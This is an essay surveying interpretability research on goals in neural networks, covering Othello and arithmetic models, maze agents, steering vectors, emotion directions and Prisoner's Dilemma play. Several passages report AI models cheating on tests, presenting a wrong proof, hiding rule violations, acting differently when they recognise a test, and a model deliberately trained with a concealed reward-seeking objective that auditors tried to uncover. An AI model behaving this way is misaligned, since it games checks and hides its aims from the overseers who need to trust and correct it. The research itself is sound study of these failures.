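Researchers have examined individual rules closely in OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters. It was trained to predict legal next moves in the board game Othello from lists of random legal moves, which didn't include the state of the board. Yet linear probes can read the board from its activations almost perfectly if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, rather than black, white and empty. When researchers edit the board in the activations, the network's predictions change to moves that are legal on the edited board.

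In 2024, researchers studied how the network works out the state of the board and found rules that apply to a pattern of pieces in one place but not to the same pattern elsewhere. One neuron fires when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already pieces on B4 and C4. It then pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The neuron also fires by mistake when B4 or C4 is "mine", and the network then doesn't reach the correct answer until later layers.

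Legal moves seem to work in a similar way. Of the 1,036 patterns of pieces that make some move legal, the group found that 75.2 per cent were covered by a neuron in the fifth to seventh layers that detected the patterns for a single move almost perfectly, or 90.6 per cent by a looser standard. Turning off one of these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5 points on average, so the network doesn't depend much on any single one. Other neurons respond mainly to how far the game has progressed, which is useful because corner squares are almost never legal early on.

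The group's best guess was that the network uses a bag of independent rules, though they could not rule out a compact algorithm working alongside them. The network's error rate of about one illegal move in 10,000 fits a collection of individually unreliable rules. But the result may partly reflect the design of transformers. A commenter pointed out that the network can't update the board move by move as a person would, because by the layer where it has worked out the board after one move, it is too late to use that board to work out the next. Few other solutions may therefore have been available during training.

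*How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) examined such a network with sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a large set of features, with only a few active at a time. Early layers detected patterns on the board, deeper layers tracked the moves, and some features corresponded to strategic ideas such as the stability of a piece. These findings don't settle whether the network combines its rules into something more compact.

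OthelloGPT's record of the board is easy to read and edit, even though hundreds of local rules produce it. If the same is true of goals, we could find a readable goal in an agent and still know little about how orderly the rest of its decision-making is.

### Arithmetic by many small votes

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found similar rules in four language models that answered questions such as "226 − 68 =". Arithmetic is a good test because it has a compact, exact method that schoolchildren learn.

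To find which components mattered, the researchers replaced each one's output in turn with its output on a question with a different answer. They then kept only the components that mattered and replaced the output of every other component with its average over many questions. This reduced model retained 96 per cent of the full model's performance on their measure. In its later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for high performance.

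Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of answers that fit it. One fires on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. Suppose a second raises the scores of answers between 155 and 165, and a third raises the scores of answers that end in 8. Then 158 is the only answer whose score all three raise, although none of them does the subtraction.

Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91 per cent of the important neurons into such types. The figure depends on categories they defined by looking at the neurons, and on a fairly loose standard that counted a neuron as a match if the questions that activated it overlapped by more than 60 per cent with those the rule should cover. They acknowledge that such categories reflect human ideas of what a rule looks like.

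The ablations are better evidence. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the questions that type applies to by an average of 29 points, from about 95 per cent, and had less effect on other questions. Several types may support each answer, which would explain the remaining accuracy. In one model, removing 25 neurons per layer, chosen because their rules applied to the question, brought accuracy close to zero. Removing randomly chosen heuristic neurons lowered accuracy far less.

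On average, the questions that the main model got wrong had more applicable neurons than the ones it got right, but together those neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer. The model therefore seems to have enough rules, though some fail to fire when they should or give the correct answer too little support. The model already relied mostly on these rules at the earliest training checkpoint where it was good at arithmetic, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

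These results have a narrow scope. The arithmetic models date from 2021 to 2024, read each number as a single unit instead of digit by digit, and had to answer immediately. A model that writes out its working can follow an explicit procedure, whatever its neurons do at each step. Unlike the maze agent, the arithmetic and Othello networks weren't pursuing goals. They show that training can produce a bundle of rules even where a compact method exists, but the Sokoban agent studied by Bush and colleagues shows that it doesn't always do so.

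### Preferences that fit a short formula

An agent's choices can be orderly whether or not it stores a goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Ross Brown and Edward James Young trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Twelve agents learned one goal each, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. The other 96 were copies of these twelve that then learned a second goal, which was always red or black.

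The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They added a new colour and two new shapes, which gave 24 objects and 276 pairs, with 100 episodes for each pair. Training had not specified how to choose between two objects.

Brown and Young tested whether each agent's choices fit a set of scores, as chess results fit Elo ratings. The probability of choosing A over B is then σ(score of A − score of B), where σ is the logistic function. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the agent picks A over B 73 per cent of the time, B over C equally often, and A over C 88 per cent of the time. No set of scores can fit an agent that usually prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

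The researchers fitted scores to three quarters of the data. In the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object 89.73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This measure ignores how strong each preference was, but it is good evidence that the preferences are mostly consistent.

The scores also reflect earlier training. Shape usually mattered more than colour. What an agent learned to value in the first stage of training still affected its choices after the second, even when the two goals shared no features. When the goals did share a feature, that feature gained value, and the new feature in the second goal gained less than it otherwise would have.

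To predict these effects from the training history, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. In place of the network's millions of weights, it represents an agent by a list w of ten numbers, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. An object is a list φ with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 elsewhere. Its value to the agent is

v = φ · Sw

where S is a table that sets how quickly each feature gains value and how far learning about one feature affects another. The probability that the agent goes to the object, when there is nothing else in the maze, is σ(v). The method then simulates training by adjusting w in small steps to increase

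J = σ(v) + τ h(σ(v))

Here h is the entropy of the choice, which is highest when the probability is one half, and the constant τ stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The gradient of J, which gives the direction and size of each step, is

∇J = (1 − τv) σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) Sᵀφ

So every step changes w along the same line, Sᵀφ, and the changes stop when v reaches 1/τ. If w₀ is the list before training, the final list is approximately

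w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / |Sᵀφ|²] Sᵀφ

The second stage of training starts from the result of the first.

In a toy case, the features are red, black, cross and ring, in that order, S has no effect, 1/τ is 2, and w starts at zero. Training on a red cross raises w to (1, 0, 1, 0), which gives the red cross a value of 2. A black cross already has a value of 1 because of its shape, so training on it next adds only 1 more, split equally between black and cross, and w becomes (1, 0.5, 1.5, 0). The weight on cross has risen, the weight on red is unchanged, and the weight on black is half what it would be after training on the black cross alone. This agent should prefer a red ring to a black ring, although its most recent goal was black. Training in the opposite order would reverse the preference.

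One set of 57 fitted constants covers 298 agents, including 190 that Brown and Young trained partly or wholly with distracting objects in the maze. When they fitted the constants only to agents with one training stage, the method still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. A version that ignored the first stage did worse. One that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order has a fairly small effect. The experiments used one network design, one training algorithm, one kind of maze and one training run per agent.

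### A short description need not be a stored one

The results don't show that the ten numbers are goals stored in the network, because the method uses only the agents' training histories and choices. A chess player's Elo rating predicts results fairly well, but we wouldn't expect to find it stored in the player's brain. It summarises the combined effect of memory, calculation, nerves and much else. An agent's preference for crosses could likewise be the total effect of many filters, each responding to a small piece of a diagonal line.

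The Craftax grafts raise the same problem, since a small edit can change what an agent pursues without containing the goal. The grafted weights could be changing which of the agent's existing rules take precedence.

A compact description of an agent's behavior is still some evidence about the inside of its network. If a few numbers predict the agent's choices across hundreds of pairs, something must keep those choices consistent, possibly a shared internal value for each feature. Researchers could test this by finding a direction in the activations that seems to represent the value of crosses, shifting it, and checking whether every choice involving a cross changes by the amount the formula predicts. If only some of those choices change, separate rules probably produce the rest.

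Failing to find a stored goal isn't conclusive either. Bush's probes were linear and covered four kinds of target, so the Craftax agent could represent its goals in some other form. A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, summarised in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, studied a maze agent that pursues several targets in sequence. The network tended to reuse patterns in its channels as it switched targets, rather than devoting particular channels to each. A search for a channel dedicated to one target could therefore miss how the agent represents that target.

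### Telling search from heuristics

Several observations under unfamiliar conditions would help to tell a search from a large set of heuristics, though each has a weakness:

- The agent pursues a new target. If a search takes its target as an input, replacing the target should redirect the agent at once, including to things it was never rewarded for. A bundle of heuristics would need new rules. The target has to be really new, because Brown and Young's agents also pursued unfamiliar objects when these resembled their training goals, and a simple rule about shape could explain that.
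- Extra computation improves its choices. A search can use more time to extend or compare plans, while a fixed rule gives the same answer however long the agent waits. But *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports that the benefit of extra steps appeared early in training and then faded on easier levels. A lack of benefit on easy problems is therefore weak evidence against search.
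- It copes when familiar cues are missing. Remove the landmark that usually accompanies the target, and a search should still find a way, while a rule that the landmark triggers should fail. The agent must still be able to work out where the target is, or the test will only show that it can't see.
- It fails on longer problems more than on odd ones. A search tends to run out of steps as solutions get longer. Heuristics are more likely to fail on unusual combinations, even when the solution is short, as the Othello rule about A4 does when one of the pieces belongs to the wrong player.

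Mixed results are likely because a search can itself consist of heuristics, such as the local rules in the Sokoban network's kernels. Retargeting therefore depends mainly on whether the rules work towards a target that someone can change separately, and the new-target test is the most direct way to check this.

The Craftax experiments didn't include a version of that test with a goal outside the agent's experience. Bush suggests that this limit may matter less for agents built on language models, which may have learned goals about almost anything from their training text. That is plausible for concepts, since a model that has read about lighthouses will represent them, but it doesn't follow that the model also has weights that would make it pursue one.

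## Goal-like directions in language models, and how reliably they steer

Unlike a game agent, whose only task is set by training, a language model gets its task from the prompt. With the same weights, it can guide a character through a maze, write a cover letter or look for a mistake in a spreadsheet, depending on the request. The task must therefore enter as text and pass through the model's activations. Training also gives the model dispositions that persist across conversations without instruction, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests or flatter the user.

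When a prompt states the task, researchers can check their reading of the task against the prompt. Dispositions come with no labels, so researchers usually have to get the model to behave in opposite ways and compare its activations.

### A stated goal and a coarse map

Arghal and colleagues also looked for a map of the grid inside GPT-OSS-20B. The model received the whole grid as text, with one token (the unit of text a model reads) per square, and wrote out its reasoning before each move. The researchers took activations from the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and gave them to a probe along with the coordinates of one square. The probe labelled that square as agent, goal, wall, open or padding. Repeating this for every square produced the map.

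A probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units labelled about 70 per cent of squares correctly, against 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. The researchers conclude that the model encodes the map non-linearly. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because of how a linear probe has to combine these inputs:

score for "goal" = w · h + ax + by + c

Here h is the list of activations, x and y are the square's coordinates, and w, a, b and c are the probe's fitted numbers. When the goal moves, h changes, but this shifts every square's score by the same amount, so the probe can't favour different squares in different grids. It would fail even if the activations encoded the goal's coordinates linearly. A fairer test would train a linear probe to predict those coordinates.

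The map is rough. The larger probe correctly labelled the goal's square 83 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on grid size, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Its single best guess was less than two steps from the goal on average, even on 15×15 grids. The probe also often missed walls.

To test whether the decoded map is related to the agent's moves, the researchers worked out the best moves on it. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded map. This suggests that many mistakes come from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than from pursuing a different goal. But in an open grid, two of the four moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so a wrong move is fairly likely to be right on a slightly different map. In grids with no loops, where usually only one move is right, the share falls to 37.4 per cent, compared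 with roughly 25 per cent for moves picked at random.

The activations change as the model reasons. Map accuracy fell from 75 per cent before reasoning to 60 per cent after it, while the plan decoder's accuracy on the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent. The earlier activations were better for predicting sequences of five moves or more, but even then the decoder got all five moves right only 7.3 per cent of the time. Reading the activations just before the model acts therefore gives a better view of its next move but a worse one of its longer-term plan.

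The stated goal isn't the only influence on the agent. In some grids it had to fetch a key to open a door, which it did every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In another set of grids, with two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key on one of them in 67.3 per cent of runs, while an indifferent agent would do so in about half. Arghal and colleagues guess that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. If so, this is a small example of a disposition from training interfering with the task in the prompt, similar to the maze agent's tendency to go to the corner. However, the system prompt also included a description of what keys do, which alone might have made the agent favour the key.

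### When the agent's moves don't follow from its map

The October 2026 follow-up by Okcu, Wang and colleagues, *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, uses the same model on a single 9×9 grid with a key and a door, and covers 3,194 decisions from 200 runs. The researchers wanted to separate three reasons for a bad move: the agent may be wrong about its situation, value the wrong outcome, or get both right and still choose badly.

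They used probes to estimate the agent's belief, which here means a probability for each possible situation (where it is, whether it holds the key, whether the door is open). To estimate its values, they fitted a score for each situation to the moves the agent actually made, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The belief-action gap is then

R = max over moves of E[value of the result] − E[value of the result of the chosen move]

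where E is the average over the situations that the agent might be in. Suppose the probes give an 80 per cent chance that the agent is at square A and a 20 per cent chance that it is at B. Moving up leads to a value of 2 from A and 0 from B, and moving right leads to a value of 1 from either. The expected values are 1.6 and 1, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 0.6. Knowing its position for certain would let it earn 1.8 on average, so its uncertainty costs another 0.2.

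The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, but the agent's estimated position became much less precise. In situations the probe hadn't seen, it placed the agent within one square of its true position 95.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 60.8 per cent after. Reasoning therefore seems to bring the agent's moves closer to its values without giving it a more accurate picture of the grid. However, the fitted values are weak evidence for this. With four moves to choose from, they predicted only 29.2 per cent of the agent's moves in unseen situations before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after, so some of the measured gap may be error in the value model.

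The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move at once. The probability of its eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The model changed its preferred move six times on average before settling on one, typically about halfway through. Corrections to its picture of the grid explain few of these changes, since the accuracy of its answers to questions about its situation changed in only 14 of 682 cases. Three times, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked its chosen direction and went that way anyway.

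Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the choice in two ways, by editing the reasoning text and by editing activations at its last 12 tokens.

| What the researchers changed | Choices that switched to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Added a sentence favouring the second-choice move, when the eventual move had a probability below 0.7 | 100% |
| The same, probability 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| The same, probability 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
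| The same, probability 0.95 or more | 62.5% |
| Added a steering vector for a move | 3.6% |
| Added a random vector of the same size | 3.6% |
| Replaced a small subspace of the activations | 0% |
| Replaced all activations at the 12 tokens, best layer | 20.8% |

The steering vector did no better than a random one, although a probe at the same site could read how settled the model's choice was. The edits tried to change which move the model chose, and a site can carry information about how settled a choice is without being a good place to change the choice itself. The edits also left the earlier reasoning untouched, and a transformer can look back at any of it. Similarly, Arghal and colleagues' edits to the same model worked only when they covered all layers at once. When a task is stated in text, changing the text is much easier than editing the model's activations.

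### Turning a contrast into a direction

For dispositions, the standard recipe is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery and others published in 2024. It takes N pairs of inputs, in which x⁺ shows the behaviour and x⁻ shows its opposite, and averages the difference in their activations at one layer:

v = (1/N) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

At run time, the researcher adds αv to the layer's activations, where α sets the strength. The method is the same as the maze team's cheese vector, except that it uses many pairs of texts instead of one pair of mazes. It needs less data than fine-tuning and does not change the weights.

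The recipe has produced directions for many behaviours. Arditi and others reported in 2024 that a single direction can switch a chat model's refusals on and off. Chen and others at Anthropic described persona vectors in 2025, which apply the same difference of averages to character traits. Anthropic later used them on Claude Mythos Preview, whose safety report (a "system card") came out in April 2026. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) describes experiments from that report in which persona vectors for traits such as perfectionism made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions during tasks.

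A change in behaviour doesn't show which part of the decision has changed. Suppose a refusal vector is built from pairs of harmful and harmless requests. Adding it to a harmless request might make the model more inclined to refuse, or it might make the model represent the request as harmful. In the second case, as with the false cheese in the maze experiments, the disposition would be intact but the model would be acting on a wrong fact. The model refuses in both cases, so counting refusals can't distinguish them.

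### Inputs that steering pushes the wrong way

A steering vector that works on average may still fail on many inputs. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) cites Tan and others (2024) for the finding that steering shifted behaviour in the opposite direction on 30 to 50 per cent of inputs. Some behaviours hardly responded, and vectors often stopped working when the prompts changed. Strong steering can also degrade the text the model writes.

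Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for ways to predict the failures, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Tan's group had found some of these sets easy to steer and others not. The best predictors came from the pairs used to build the vector. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences within each pair pointed the same way across pairs, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector.

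A toy example shows why agreement between pairs matters. If two pairs have the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), their average is (1, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with it. If the differences are (1, 2) and (1, −2), the average is still (1, 0), but it describes neither pair well because each difference has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with it.

Braun also built vectors from seven types of prompt. The vectors for a given behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same sets of questions. This suggests that reliability depends more on how the model represents a behaviour than on how someone words the examples. Braun concludes that a single straight direction is too simple for many behaviours. If he is right, better prompts will not fix the problem, though researchers can use his measurements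 to tell which vectors to distrust.

Azizi and colleagues offer a different explanation and a repair. They found that small changes to the steering vector affect a model's output far more along a few directions in activation space than along the rest. To identify these directions, they computed the steering Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of a loss with respect to the steering vector. The loss is low when the model's first word signals the wanted behaviour. The output is most sensitive to changes along the Hessian's top eigenvectors, which they call sharp directions. The effect of moving along these directions varies a great deal from one input to the next.

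Suppose a steering vector is (10, 2), where the second number is its component along a sharp direction. On one input, the behaviour gains 0.1 for each unit of the first component and 1 for each unit of the second, for a total shift of 1 + 2 = 3. On another input, the sharp direction happens to work in reverse, and the shift is 1 − 2 = −1. Removing the second component leaves a shift of +1 on both. The sharp part made up only 4 per cent of the vector's squared length (4 out of 104), and the cleaned vector points almost the same way as before, with a cosine of 0.98. The general formula is

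v_cleaned = v − Σ (eᵢ · v) eᵢ

where the eᵢ are the sharpest directions. The researchers removed 15 of them, which they estimated from 12 prompts in about 40 seconds per layer.

They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on positive sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal. Sharp directions made up 1 to 5 per cent of the ordinary vectors' squared length. Steering with the sharp part alone moved behaviour the wrong way on 53 to 100 per cent of inputs, depending on the model, task and layer, though the low end is close to chance. In open-ended writing, the cleaned vector beat the ordinary one in all 25 conditions.

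This is the most practical answer so far to the failures that Tan's group reported, but it leaves some doubts. The researchers also found that ordinary vectors had the wrong sign at most layers on three of the four tasks. This may be because of the measure, which is the probability of one opening word, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. A vector could make an answer warmer overall and still make that word less likely. The longer texts, which automatic classifiers scored, are a better guide. They show that cleaning a vector helps on average, but not how many inputs the cleaned vector steers the wrong way.

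### Edited states and real ones

Even when steering works, it may put the model in a state that no prompt would produce. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a limited context can receive only a finite number of prompts, so only a finite number of activation vectors can arise naturally. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, under ordinary assumptions about how training begins, steered activations match those of a real prompt with probability zero. This holds for random vectors and for the difference-of-averages vectors above. Even a vector designed to match another prompt's activations exactly at one token fails to match them at the next.

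An exact match is a very strict standard, though, since even a random nudge too small to change any output would produce a state that no prompt matches exactly. To interpret steering, we need to know how far the steered state lies from natural ones and whether some prompt would produce similar behaviour. The experiments address this more directly than the proof does. On three open models, the researchers tried to recover a prompt token by token from the steered activations, and separately tried prompts filled with worked examples. Neither method came close to the steered activations or reproduced the steered answers. A failed search can't rule out a prompt that would have come closer, but these were serious attempts.

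The maze team knew that their edit imitated a maze without cheese, but steering with a vector averaged over many texts usually doesn't imitate any specific situation.

Results can be hard to interpret when researchers use steering to find out how a model would behave if it thought differently. Mishra and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude 4.5. The model gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests, but it gave more when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test, with a misalignment rate of 8 per cent in one trial. The increase might show how the model behaves when it takes a situation to be real, or it might come from disturbing the model's activations. Steering with a random vector of the same size can help separate these explanations. So can rewriting the tests to look more realistic, because that keeps the model in states that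 real prompts produce.

### Whether a direction tracks the right variable

Preferences between outcomes are closer to goals than traits are. Mazeika and others (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) fitted utilities to language models' choices between pairs of outcomes, then trained probes to predict those utilities from the models' activations. Brown and Young fitted scores to their maze agents' choices in much the same way. In both cases, a good fit doesn't show that the network stores what the scores describe. The probes could be detecting something correlated with the utilities, such as how pleasant an outcome sounds.

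The best-documented case of this difficulty concerns emotions. In April 2026, Sofroniew and others at Anthropic reported directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 171 emotion concepts. They derived the directions from stories the model wrote, after telling it to depict a given emotion in each story without naming it or using its synonyms. The directions are arranged roughly as human emotions are in psychology, by how pleasant and how intense they are. Steering along them changes the model's behaviour. For example, adding the "desperation" direction made the model more likely to cheat on tasks by satisfying the test rather than the request. The researchers call these states functional emotions and do not claim that the model feels anything.

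These directions follow whichever emotion fits the current context and don't persist as a mood, so they are not quite dispositions. They also respond in the same way whether the situation is a fictional character's, the user's or the model's own. A high "desperation" reading could therefore come from text about a desperate person. Chalmers described the same ambiguity in a network that represents a war, which it may be predicting or intending.

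Another problem is that banning an emotion's name from the stories evidently doesn't remove its vocabulary. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) followed the same protocol with twelve emotions but read the stories without a language model. It represented each story by the average of its words' static vectors, which are lists of numbers that stay the same for a word in every context. These averages were enough to identify the right emotion for 41 to 51 per cent of stories on new topics, against 8.3 per cent for guessing. When stories were scored for a single emotion, a story with that emotion scored higher than a story with one of the other eleven 84 to 88 per cent of the time. The original stories are not public, so this was a test of the method and not of Claude's own directions. The result undermines the argument from decoding, but the stories' vocabulary can't explain why adding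 the directions changes what Claude does.

Peiris accepts that steering works but questions what it acts on. She proposes that the model instead represents situations by features such as how constrained it is, how closely someone is watching and whether an action can be undone. Because people describe such situations in emotional language, the emotion directions would partly overlap with the directions for these features. Steering along "desperation" would then work as a proxy for steering along the situational features, and would fail wherever the emotion direction doesn't match them.

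Her evidence comes from Anthropic's own results. In Claude Mythos Preview, directions for pleasant emotions increased destructive actions, while unpleasant ones reduced them. Vectors for paranoia, an emotion, and perfectionism, a trait, also reduced them, which makes sense if both mark a situation that calls for care. Yet the unpleasant "desperation" signal rose before the model cheated on tasks it couldn't solve. In one episode, when the model was trying to prove something unprovable, its "desperation" signal fell as it settled on a trivial trick, and "satisfied" and "hopeful" rose as it presented the wrong proof. Steering Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation increased cheating without making the text sound desperate, while steering it away from calm increased cheating and made the text visibly agitated.

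None of this refutes the emotional account. Different unpleasant emotions can have different effects, and a desperate agent can write composed prose. Someone who thinks they have solved a problem may feel satisfied even when the answer is wrong. The situational account is also hard to test as long as "the appropriate pattern for the situation" can cover any outcome. Peiris proposes deciding between the accounts by checking the emotion directions in episodes where the model hid a rule violation. Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to analyse some of these episodes, but its report gives no emotion readings for them. If the emotion directions stayed flat while the concealment features were strongly active, monitoring emotions would miss the behaviour people most need to catch. Her note contains no new data, so the question remains open.

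Anthropic's report gives a further reason not to take the names of directions literally. When Anthropic compared emotion probes with the tasks its models preferred, the probes' activity correlated with intensity (0.35 to 0.43 across models) but only weakly or inconsistently with pleasantness (−0.14 to 0.22). A high reading on a pleasant emotion is therefore a poor guide to what the model prefers. Goldenberg's *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) makes a related point from psychology. Emotions in animals reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, but he finds evidence only that Claude's representations change its output.

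### Putting a hidden objective into words

All these methods need a researcher to choose a concept in advance, so they help little when nobody suspects the goal. Marks and others built a test case in 2025 by training a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden objective, which was to do whatever reward models score highly. Reward models are the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the variant on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models. One bias was for recipes that contain chocolate, and another was against advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Its preference for chocolate in recipes is one result of the hidden objective.

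Bricken and others had language model agents audit this model. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other text. This is a serious limitation, because an auditor with the training data could search it instead.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried a different tool on the same model. A natural-language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation vector and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor, which sees only the description, tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, and the researchers measure this by the fraction of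 variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A value of 0 means the text is no more useful than always guessing the mean, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in this objective requires readable text, so the researchers first trained both parts on ordinary summaries. Without that step, some runs produced gibberish even as the reconstruction improved.

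In the new audit, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the model organism and could use the autoencoder's descriptions. It succeeded if its report showed that the model knew its odd habits were documented errors of reward models. Agents with the autoencoder succeeded without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable help. Typically, an agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions for different points in the answer, and found one that mentioned known biases of reward models.

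The verbaliser started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had also learned about the fictional study. The activations might have encoded only "chocolate in a savoury recipe", with the verbaliser adding the link to reward models itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this general worry. One result counts against it here: autoencoders trained at a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. If the verbaliser's own knowledge of the study were the source, reward models would presumably have come up there too. But even an accurate description would show only that the model connects its habit with reward models, which is all the success criterion requires, and not that the connection causes the habit.

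Elsewhere, the researchers tested causes by editing descriptions. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyme after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before it began the second line, the descriptions suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the descriptions, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations at one token. The model then most often ended with "mouse" or "house", though the method succeeded only about half the time and some lines were garbled. Replacing the activation outright didn't work on this model.

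A second test comes closer to a goal. The prompt asked for a random odd number, but a formula in the system prompt rewarded even ones. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward did appear in the descriptions. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and steered with the difference, which produced more odd answers than a random vector did. Like the false cheese in the maze, the edit changed what the model represented as rewarded but not its tendency to seek reward. The effect depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

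Many details in the descriptions are false. For example, a description of a text about Korean history might name a source that the text doesn't mention. The rate of such errors stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about general themes and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more reliable. Deleting true claims worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference is too noisy to check single claims. These checks all concern text the model has read, and nobody has comparable ground truth for claims about what the model intends.

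The nearest substitute is to change a hidden state in a known direction and see whether the descriptions change to match. The researchers did this for a model's awareness that it is being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each conversation and counted the conversation as aware if any description mentioned a test. The method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. It flagged more than 5 per cent of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the model never mentioned a test in its answers. Steering towards or away from test awareness raised or lowered the measure as expected, and more realistic prompts tended to lower it. The measure is therefore useful for comparing situations, but its absolute value means little. On one evaluation it detected less awareness than the model had openly written.

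The method also generates about 500 tokens of description for every activation, so an auditor can apply it only to selected passages of a long conversation. More fundamentally, some information may not translate into words at all. For example, a model might be unable to describe a trigger implanted in it even when a simple probe can detect the trigger, and every description could miss a hidden goal stored in the same way.

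## Strategic choices in language models: cooperation, taking sides and deception

A commitment involves another party with something to lose. The closest experiments are therefore those in which a language model's choice affects someone else, such as whether to cooperate, how much money to share or whether to deceive. The standard setting is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *What Suppresses Nash Equilibrium Play in Large Language Models?*, used these payoffs, with the agent's listed first:

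| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player scores higher by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing only their own. Both would still score higher if they both cooperated. A promise to cooperate does little by itself, because the player who made it still scores higher by breaking it. Repeating the game can help, because players can punish earlier defections.

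### Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, using the logit lens. This method applies the model's final output step to the activations at each layer to show which word the model would favour if it stopped there. The favoured word was "Defect" from layer 0 to layer 23, then changed at layer 24 to "Cooperate", which reached 84 per cent at layer 30. They concluded that the model works out the equilibrium and then suppresses it.

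The evidence for suppression is weaker than this suggests. The last layer reversed the shift, so the final output gave "Defect" a probability of 62 per cent. A linear probe for whether the model would defect was at most 56 per cent accurate, where guessing would give 50. The early preference could also come from the prompt, which included the words "Nash: both defect, but mutual cooperation is Pareto optimal".

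Lekeas and Stamatopoulos acknowledge this confound in a later version of the paper, retitled *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, and correct other points. They had attributed the pull towards cooperation to training on human ratings, but the base model, which never had that training, showed a stronger pull that peaked near 99 per cent and never reversed. They had also reported that removing the attention heads that track the opponent's moves changed nothing. They redid that experiment because their code had never removed the heads.

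To change the model's choice, the researchers built a cooperative direction from the difference between prompts with a history of mutual cooperation and prompts in which the opponent had been defecting. In the later version, subtracting this vector raised the probability of "Defect" from about 61 to 99.5 per cent, and adding a large multiple of it raised "Cooperate" to 95 per cent. They also tried clamping, which replaces the activations' component along the direction with a fixed value c:

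h′ = h − (h · v)v + cv

Here v is the direction, scaled to length 1. The probability of "Cooperate" was almost zero with c at −30 and 92.5 per cent with c at +30.

Steering can therefore move the relative probability of two words across almost its whole range at the point where the model should name its move. The prompts left out the formatting that normally marks a user's turn, and in the published samples the model didn't name a move in its first eight tokens. Without steering, it wrote "Please respond with your answer", and under the strongest steering it wrote repeated non-Latin characters. Clamping kept the text readable but still produced no move. The edits clearly shift the relative probability of the two words, but these samples don't show that they control what an agent would play.

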